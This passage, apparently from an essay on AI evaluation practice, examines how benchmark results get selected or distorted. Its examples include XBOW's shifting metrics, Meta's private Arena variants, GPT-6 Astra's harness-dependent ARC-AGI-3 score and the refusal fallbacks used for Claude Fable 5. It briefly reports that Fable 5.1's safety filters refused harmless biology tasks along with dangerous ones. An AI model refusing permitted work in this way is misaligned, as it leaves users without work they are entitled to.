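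By June, XBOW had described all three models as efficient. In April, it called Opus 4.7 "more efficient" than Opus 4.6, measured by total tokens. In May, it called Mythos Preview unprecedented, measured by output tokens. In June, Ford wrote that GPT-5.5 had "the best vulnerability discovery efficiency of any model we tested", in a post that also names Mythos among the models tested. He didn't define efficiency, but he may have meant results per dollar, which would fit XBOW's finding in May that GPT-5.5 was often the better buy. The three statements can all be true, but the word "efficient" alone would have given a customer little help in choosing between the models.

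### What counts in XBOW's favour

XBOW was open about changing its metric, so it would be unfair to conclude that it searched for whatever made each new model look good. It told readers that Opus 4.7 had looked weak, and explained the switch and the behaviour that had prompted it, although it could have published only the token comparison without anyone outside knowing. For Mythos Preview, it showed comparisons by both actions and tokens, and acknowledged that the advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller when measured by actions.

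XBOW also published unfavorable findings about Mythos Preview. It criticized the model's cost and reported that the model scored lower than Opus 4.6 on judging whether scripts were safe to run, a test that an evaluator wanting only to please Anthropic could have left out. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, scored 90.1% on the same test, but Ziegler warned that XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku and that Opus 4.6 was the fairer comparison.

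XBOW's later reports make the choice of metric more visible. *The Rise of Affordable Models*, from July 2026, argues that the "best" model depends on whether a user cares most about ability, speed or cost. *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, from the same month, compares models by iterations, cost and tokens. With enough iterations, Grok 4.5 solved about 93% of the benchmark, slightly more than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did better in shorter runs. At about $1 per attempt, Grok solved roughly 75%, compared with about 65% for the nearest alternatives. GLM 5.2 was better for very small budgets, and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead for large ones.

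Curves that cover every budget from a few cents upwards are much more useful than a single ranking, because customers can look up their own budget. But a good new model will usually lead at some budgets, and the evaluator can still build the headline around that range after seeing the results. XBOW also described where Grok loses, so readers can judge whether the range from $1 to $10 deserves the emphasis.

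### When a change of metric is justified

Evaluators sometimes have to change their metrics. A benchmark built for models that take long steps may be wrong for one that takes short steps, and continuing to use it would mislead people. Readers need to be able to tell whether a change corrected the measurement or was merely convenient, and they can partly do so from the published report without knowing anyone's motives.

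The strongest sign is that the evaluator chose the new metric before seeing the results it applies to. XBOW couldn't meet this standard for Opus 4.7, because the odd result revealed the problem. It could have met the standard for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview by making tokens the main measurement, since it had published its reasons for preferring them on April 16. Instead, it led with miss rates in one report and relative cuts in the other. It brought tokens back for Mythos Preview, but counted only output tokens and added odds.

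A justified change should also apply to every model in the comparison, including older ones and those it makes look worse. If small steps distort a count of actions, large steps distort it too, so GPT-5's result from August 2025 needed the same correction as Opus 4.7's. Evaluators may give each model different prompts to find out the best it can do, but they should always score the outputs in the same way, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments.

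XBOW was considering different prompts for Opus 4.7 and had begun testing one with a warning that iterations were limited and encouragement to take more ambitious steps. This could be a fair way to find out what the model can do, provided XBOW doesn't adjust the prompt on the same applications it uses for the final score. The International Network calls tuning on the test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests reserving around 20% to 30% of the items for the final evaluation and not looking at them until the tuning is over.

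The easiest safeguard is to keep reporting the old metric, since the evaluator already has the numbers. XBOW did this for Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.7, it described the old result in words but didn't state how many vulnerabilities the model had found under the fixed limit. AISI was stricter. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for all models so that results stayed comparable, while warning that the limit lowered their success rates. However, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks even under the limit, so the old metric had become almost useless for telling them apart.

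### Registering the metric in advance

Researchers in other fields preregister their studies to show that they chose a metric beforehand. Before collecting data, they file a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. They can still report anything unexpected, but must label it exploratory. The International Network describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations and recommends that evaluators approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they begin setting up the model.

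For XBOW, such a document could have been short, naming only the applications, a primary measurement such as the miss rate after a fixed number of output tokens, and the older models for comparison. Had XBOW registered a limit on completions before testing Opus 4.7, it would have had to report the weak result first. It could then have added the token comparison and its explanation, and readers would have known which comparison XBOW had planned.

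Early access is often short and secret, but an evaluator can register a test before it knows about the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows one way to do this. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers first tried their protocol on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered it with rules for which future models would qualify. They then ran the main test on the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, and follow-up tests on five later ones, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A firm like XBOW, which tests each new model on the same benchmark, could register once and use the plan for every launch.

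Registration can also cover details that seem minor. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes putting the predictions, pass and fail criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts into one file before testing three leading models. The concern was that criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword after the answers come in. Partner evaluators that grade legal advice or the safety of a script face the same risk.

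Some evaluators can't publish such a plan because it would reveal their test or the existence of an unreleased model. They could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan, and release the plan itself later. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so anyone could confirm that the released plan is the original and check whether the evaluator followed it. The hash needs a trustworthy date, and it can't rule out that the evaluator filed several plans and revealed only one.

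*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations, but almost none seem to be registered in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for documenting scores, looked for preregistration in 635 benchmarks and found it in none, according to a project page on the funding site Manifund. The project's author is developing a tool for advance registration and so has an interest in showing that preregistration is rare.

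A registered metric can still be a bad one. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science) acknowledges that registration doesn't guarantee that a study measures what it is meant to, and that fixing too much in advance can be needlessly restrictive. A firm could also register a metric that it already knows will favour a particular developer, or one that favours its own product. Even if XBOW had registered the comparison between live-site access and source code months ahead, it would still have been testing the part of the work that it sells.

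## Publishing only the best results

An evaluator can register a metric, keep to it, and still mislead readers by measuring twenty times and publishing only the highest score. XBOW changed its metric from one report to the next, whereas here the metric stays the same and the evaluator or developer chooses which results to publish. A developer often has many to choose from, because it may have tested dozens of versions of a model in several harnesses and received scores from dozens of partners. Even if every published score is correct, readers will be misled if they assume the best result is typical.

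### How far the best score exaggerates

Imagine that a developer tests *N* variants of a model, all equally good. Each score misses the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of *s*. On average, the highest score will exceed the true value by

*c* × *s*,

where *c* is the expected value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested (*N*) | *c* |
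|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Most of the exaggeration comes from the first few variants. The first ten add about 1.5*s*, and the next 17 add less than 0.5*s*.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of *t*, the best score will exceed the average variant's quality by *c* × √(*s*² + *t*²), but only part of that is exaggeration:

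*c* × *s*² / √(*s*² + *t*²).

When a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, part of that score's lead over the average variant is luck. The rest is a real gain, because the developer has found a better model. With ten variants, if the true scores and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score is about 22 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is luck.

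A developer can remove the exaggeration by testing the winning variant again and publishing only the second score. Collecting more data also helps, since quadrupling the number of votes or tasks halves the random error.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into a rating for each model. As on the Elo scale, the gap between two models' ratings corresponds to how often one beats the other.

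Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under false names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much this helps them in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private tests, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025, including the models' answers about their identity. They traced 27 anonymous models to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found no private models from academic labs.

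The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Instead, they ran a small test, submitting two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers ranked in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

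Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently. Their summary of findings says that testing 10 variants gains about 100 points, while their description of the simulation says that testing 20 gains about 50. Even the smaller gain is mostly real. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The margins of error for the two Aya copies, roughly 21 points either way, imply a random error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% intervals. On those assumptions, luck accounts for about 8 of the 50 points, and the rest comes from finding a variant that voters really prefer.

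Several of the authors work at Cohere, which made the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It says the 100-point gain depends on a variance that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the effect "an order of magnitude less than claimed".

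LMArena has the better argument about the size of the exaggeration. With 50 variants, an 11-point exaggeration implies a random error of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. A model that is really 11 points better than another would win only 51.6% of their direct comparisons. But leaderboard scores are often close together, so 11 points can move a model several places. The exaggeration is also largest at launch, when the most people are looking at the score. If LMArena keeps the earlier votes in the score, another 3,000 votes will only cut the exaggeration roughly in half.

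LMArena also points out that the two Aya copies' margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That's true, but noise alone can raise a developer's published score, because a developer allowed to choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

LMArena also argues that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good for everyone. This holds if the developer releases the variant that won. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a special version. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's April 2025 statement, which said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version that people could download.

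The researchers accuse LMArena of favouring large companies through an unstated policy. LMArena replies that it accepts as many variants from any provider as its system can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the accusation, though the researchers say Cohere had submitted none before it began preparing this study.

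LMArena is less convincing when it denies that the policy was unstated. It's right that LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules for testing unreleased models anonymously and sharing the results privately. But in the same reply, LMArena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy did not make this clear.

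Developers whose models appear on Arena see many of the questions users ask, and the researchers found that training on such data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that the gain may not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge. That's a fair objection to the size of the gain, although the researchers note that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's.

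LMArena also says open models make up 40.9% of its activity, not 8.8%. The published paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are free to download but less open. Together, these come close to LMArena's figure. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

### What Arena's rules say now

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. It sets no fixed limit on variants beyond what Arena's system can handle, and developers may still get results privately and withdraw a model before the test ends. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400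 public models.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025 it has also marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. LMArena's original proposal covered only developers who tested more than ten variants in parallel, but it specified a threshold of 2,000 new votes. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as the researchers had also requested.

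The new label deals fairly well with luck, but it doesn't include the number of variants the developer tried, which would help readers judge how closely the developer had fitted its model to Arena's voters.

### One model in two harnesses

Developers can also choose among harnesses, which can change a score far more than random error does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives all twelve results.

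| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. Choosing the best of the six effort levels gained OpenAI little, because the six adapter scores are within about three points of each other. Changing the harness changed the best score by 37 points.

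OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness but doesn't mention Astra's score of 62.7% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures. It also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, so the launch table probably understated what Opus 5 could do with similar help.

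OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because the adapter uses documented features that any customer can turn on, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. A customer would be foolish to choose the setup that scores lower and costs more. ARC Prize uses the harnesses to measure both how models compare under equal conditions and how well each does with its maker's tools, and it now publishes both scores. The problem is putting one kind of score next to the other. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%.

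The practice is older than Astra, though the gaps used to be smaller. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan describes how OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024 with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step but listed other models' scores without such prompting. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. In the caption, OpenAI disclosed the prompting for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models had gone without it.

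### Launch figures that changed within hours

OpenAI revised several numbers on Astra's launch page within two days of publishing it. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in her Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The last column below combines the changes she found with the figures now on OpenAI's page.

| Test | Model | First version | Changed to | Later |
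|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
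| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Astra's own coding score also rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. In the draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9% matches ARC Prize's result at high effort. This fits the disclaimer on OpenAI's page that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

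OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of "available model performance". Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points looks too large to be that kind of variation, but most of the changes in FrontierMath scores are consistent with it, because the test has only 41 problems and ten points is about four of them. OpenAI said that Sol's higher ExploitBench score came instead from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

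The evidence is mixed for TNW's view that the changes mostly favoured Astra. Lowering Fable 5.1's mathematics score made Astra look better, but raising Sol's ExploitBench score narrowed Astra's lead, and Anthropic's models gained on HealthBench. OpenAI also reversed the two changes that had helped Astra most, which an evaluator seeking only the best numbers would have kept.

The episode does show that a developer may have many defensible scores on launch day. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes are normal because the model, settings and grading are often still changing. He wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. Here, readers who saw the page at five o'clock and readers who saw it the next day got different figures with no explanation.

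### Which partner findings reach the launch page

A developer also chooses which of its partners' findings to publish. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 4.7, published on April 16, 2026, included 28 comments from early-access testers. All are favourable, and about a dozen give a figure. None describes a task on which the model did worse than its predecessor.

XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, called Opus 4.7 "a step change" for computer use because it scored 98.5% on XBOW's visual-acuity test, compared with 54.5% for Opus 4.6. He added that XBOW's "single biggest Opus pain point effectively disappeared". Opus 4.7 clicked the right button in 197 of the test's 200 cases and Opus 4.6 in 109, a difference too large to be due to chance.

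XBOW's own post, published the same day, also included the model's weak first result under a fixed number of steps. In that post, Ziegler explained that recent Opus models had been getting worse at the visual test, so part of the improvement was a recovery from an unusually low score. Neither point appeared in the comment on Anthropic's page. De Moor may have left them out himself, since a company writing two sentences for a launch page has its own reasons to be positive.

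Readers also don't know how many testers the 28 came from. If 200 firms, about as many as OpenAI had for GPT-5.5, each ran one noisy comparison of an old model with a new one that was no better, about 100 would see an improvement. A developer could fill a launch page with honest comments from those firms. The comments for Opus 4.7 are stronger evidence than that because some of the gains are large, but the small gains are weak evidence. Bolt's gain of "up to 10%" on app-building involves a second selection because it describes only the best cases.

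Developers' results tables are often more balanced than the comments around them. In its footnotes for Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it raised Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, from 66.6 to 73.8 after finding better harness settings, which made Opus 4.7's progress look smaller. OpenAI's page for Astra shows the model 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's main index and only 0.3 points ahead of Sol.

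Partner results can also be published with details of who measured them and under what rules. When Anthropic later published Claude Opus 5.5's score on Zapier's AutomationBench, it said that Zapier had run the test during early access and had counted every intervention by the model's safeguards as a failure, which Anthropic thought made the score too low. Most of the 28 comments give readers less information than this.

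### Benchmarks that only one company reports

Developers also select among benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 companies and research groups released in 2025. After merging minor variants of the same test, they counted 231 different benchmarks mentioned in the announcements.

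Of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements analysed, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most common benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%. A reader who wants to compare two new models will therefore often find few scores in common.

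Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning or "cost-efficient intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their counts are consistent with that but don't prove it. Some of the models produce images, audio or video, so they need different tests from a chatbot. New benchmarks start with few users, and developers have good reason to drop an old one when every model scores near the top. The researchers also left out system cards, where a company may report results missing from the announcement.

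When each developer reports a different set of benchmarks, readers can't tell whether a missing benchmark was never run or the model did badly on it. GPT-4o's announcement included six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 two months earlier. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had lost on the other four, but OpenAI may just have wanted a shorter table. Readers can look for dropped benchmarks by comparing an announcement with the same company's previous one.

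## Estimated and imputed figures

Evaluators often fill blanks in a results table with estimates, or publish numbers that rest partly on assumptions. In print, these numbers look the same as measured results, whereas a blank would at least show readers that something is missing.

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 143.7 million output tokens when it ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort. Its cost of $3.76 per task is a derived figure, calculated from the tokens used and Anthropic's prices. It also said that a task would have cost about $5.16 if Anthropic hadn't cut its charge for text that the model rereads from storage. This figure is an estimate because it assumes that nothing else would have changed.

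An interpolated figure is an estimate between two measured points. If a model passes 60% of tasks with 40 actions and 70% with 80, linear interpolation gives 65% with 60 actions. An imputed figure is a value assigned to a missing result, such as a zero for a task that the model refused.

### When a missing result matters

Suppose a model would pass 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, but a server fault deletes ten runs at random. On average, the model would have passed six of those ten, so it still scores about 54 out of 90, or 60%. The loss makes the score less precise but does not bias it.

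Suppose the tester drops ten tasks because the model ran out of time on them, and the model would have failed all ten. The score rises from 60% to 67% (60 out of 90), and a reader could not detect the problem from the remaining 90 results.

Refusals are rarely random, because safety filters react to the subject of a task. The biology software company LatchBio found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In 40% of those cases, it had opened a biological data file. The refusals affected both harmless and dangerous tasks. A score based only on the tasks that Fable 5.1 finished therefore leaves out particular kinds of biology.

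Sometimes a whole test is missing for a reason unrelated to the likely score. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Such a gap still distorts an average if the missing test is harder or easier than the others, as in this invented example.

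| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | – | 65 |
| Model B | 78 | 68 | 58 | 48 | 20 | 54.4 |

Model A seems to lead by 10.6 points. On the four tests that both models took, A averages 65 and B averages 63, so A's lead is 2 points. The rest of the gap is there only because B took the hard fifth test and A didn't. Averaging the available scores has the same effect as giving A a 65 on that test, where B scored 20 despite doing almost as well as A on the other four.

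If A would score *x* on test 5, its average over all five is

(260 + *x*) / 5,

which runs from 52 to 72. A falls behind B only if *x* is below 12. A reader might guess that A would keep its 2-point lead and score 22, for an average of 56.4. That's a sensible guess if A missed the test by chance. If A's developer ran the test, got a 5 and left it out, A's real average is 53 and B is the better model. The range from 52 to 72 is correct in either case.

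### Fable 5 and its stand-in

Testers of Claude Fable 5 had gaps to fill whenever its safety filters blocked a request, usually about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests automatically, while testers who used the API got a refusal unless they turned on this fallback. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

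Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on and combined both models' answers into one score. That score was 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, with Opus 4.8 answering roughly 8% of tasks. Because Artificial Analysis published that rate, readers can check how much the lead depends on the fallback. If every task counted equally, treating all the fallback tasks as failures would lower the score by up to 8 points, more than the lead. The real drop would be smaller, since Opus 4.8 must have failed some of those tasks.

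The same check works for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering the 9% of questions that were flagged. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46%. If Opus 4.8 got every flagged question right, Fable 5's own answers earned only 44 of the 53 points, which would put Fable 5 behind Opus 4.8 when every refusal counts as a failure. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, Fable 5's own answers earned about 49 points, which would keep it ahead.

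A fallback rate should state whether it counts sessions, tasks or tokens. Anthropic said that the filters are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis found that they were triggered in 8% of tasks. Both can be right, because a benchmark full of science questions triggers the filters more often than ordinary use does. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. This doesn't show that the rate had halved since Fable 5, because the 8% figure was a share of tasks, not tokens.

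Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, also used the fallback. On launch day, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) named four benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected but didn't give the size of the effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of Vals AI's scores, one with Opus 4.8's answers and one with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered Fable 5's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th.

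The 37.6 points between the two GPQA scores come from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Customers without the fallback therefore can't rely on the higher score. The lower score reflects the refusals, so it is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows.

By September, Vals AI was also publishing counts. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks that involved a fallback model and the score if those tasks count as failures. Readers can use these figures to calculate the number of passes and a third score, for the tasks that Fable 5.1 completed without help. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of varied command-line tasks, and the filters affected SRE Bench more than any other test.

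| Test | With fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Only tasks without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% (227 of 267) | 79.0% (211 of 267) | 86.5% (211 of 244) |
| SRE Bench | 22.9% (60 of 262) | 10.7% (28 of 262) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

The three scores on SRE Bench range from about 11% to 42%. The highest is not a reliable estimate of Fable 5.1's score on the whole test, because the filters may have let the easier tasks through. Checking this would require other models' results on the same 67 tasks.

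Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, made that kind of comparison for Fable 5. On the tasks it handled alone, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Over all tasks, including those that Opus 4.8 took over, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The ranking was the same both ways. However, The Batch reports refusals on about 35% of tasks, while the pass rates it gives would imply that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15%. Published counts, like those from Vals AI, would resolve the discrepancy.

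### Blocked runs as failures

Zapier counted blocked runs as failures in the score that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, other benchmarks on the same page used fallback models, with Opus 4.8 finishing the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finishing those on biology and on developing large language models. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists Fable 5.1 "with Opus 5 Fallback", so that score combines two models' results and is not directly comparable with the Opus 5.5 score on Anthropic's page.

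Anthropic discloses the strict rule in its footnotes but doesn't give the number of blocked runs, which would show how far the rule lowered the score. For example, if Zapier had reported a score of 40% with 5% of runs blocked, the score with a fallback would be between 40% and 45%.

The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that will use the model without a fallback needs the strict score, while one that will use the fallback needs the blended score. Someone worried about what the underlying model could do if misused needs a test with the filters off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that such a test describes a version the public can't use, and that any score with the filters on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. The second objection is a good reason to date the score.

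### What Mythos Preview would cost

When XBOW ranked models by "estimated running cost" in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale. The only basis Ziegler gives for its cost is Anthropic's remark that it would be five times as expensive as an Opus model. The remark was a sound starting point because it matches the price that Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists for participants. They pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers couldn't get that price.

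The cost of a job depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5 and a lower price for rereading stored text, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost 20% more per task because it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Ziegler doesn't state how many tokens each model used in the cost comparison or whether he allowed for discounts on stored text. For Fable 5.1, the lower price for stored text saved about $1.40, or 27%, on a task that would otherwise have cost $5.16.

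The estimate also soon became outdated. On June 9, four weeks after XBOW's report, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens and told users of Mythos Preview to expect similar or somewhat better performance. To be cheaper than Opus on a given job, a model at five times the price has to use less than a fifth of the tokens, while a model at twice the price has to use less than half. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the price had dropped again, to $8 and $40. XBOW couldn't have predicted these prices in May, but if it had published the token counts, readers could have redone the ranking at each new price.

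Ziegler supports his conclusion with *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from the blog Point Estimate. The post plotted the UK AI Security Institute's results on its 32-step simulated network attack by estimated cost, whereas the institute had plotted them by tokens used. The two models were nearly tied for a given number of tokens, but the post estimated that GPT-5.5 was 4 to 5 times cheaper per token, so GPT-5.5 came out ahead on cost. The post also changed the horizontal axis from a logarithmic to a linear scale, which affects how large the gap looks.

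Point Estimate's version is easier to check because it uses public results and states the price ratio. However, it appeared before the institute published results for a newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A better score for the same number of tokens would reduce GPT-5.5's cost advantage, so the analysis gives XBOW less support than it seemed to in May.

### A line across a gap

XBOW's April post on GPT-5.5 includes a chart of how well models found vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. An online commenter objected that the chart had no result for Opus 4.7 with access to source code, but that a line across the gap suggested a value near 60. XBOW doesn't mention a missing value or explain the line in the text of the post.

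If the commenter described the chart correctly, the line provides no information about Opus 4.7. Interpolation makes sense along a quantity such as a budget, where 60 actions lie between 40 and 80. Model names and test types have no such order, so rearranging them can change the height at which the line crosses the gap without changing any result.

In XBOW's defence, it never states a score for Opus 4.7 with source code in the post, and charting software often joins points by default. The commenter suggested a bar chart, which would have left a visible gap. XBOW handled the next case better, leaving Opus 4.7 off a chart in the May report and giving its reason.

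### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with missing results on a much larger scale. Its Capabilities Index gives each of 264 models a single number, using scores from 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. *Overview*, also from Epoch AI, gives the number of benchmarks as 41. Many of the older models were never tested on the newer benchmarks, so a simple average would have the same problem as the average for models A and B.

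The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, for example, are about equally difficult, but a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

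Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores that exist. It doesn't treat a missing score as a zero or as the model's own average. In the example above, B's low score shows that test 5 is hard, and the other four tests show that A is slightly better than B. If all five tests have the same slope, the formula predicts about 21.5 for A on test 5. A's average would then be 56.3, close to the rough guess of 56.4.

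The index has no natural units, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch gives every other model a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near zero or 100% gives little information about the model's position on the index.

Epoch also adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the tests. The adjustment amounts to

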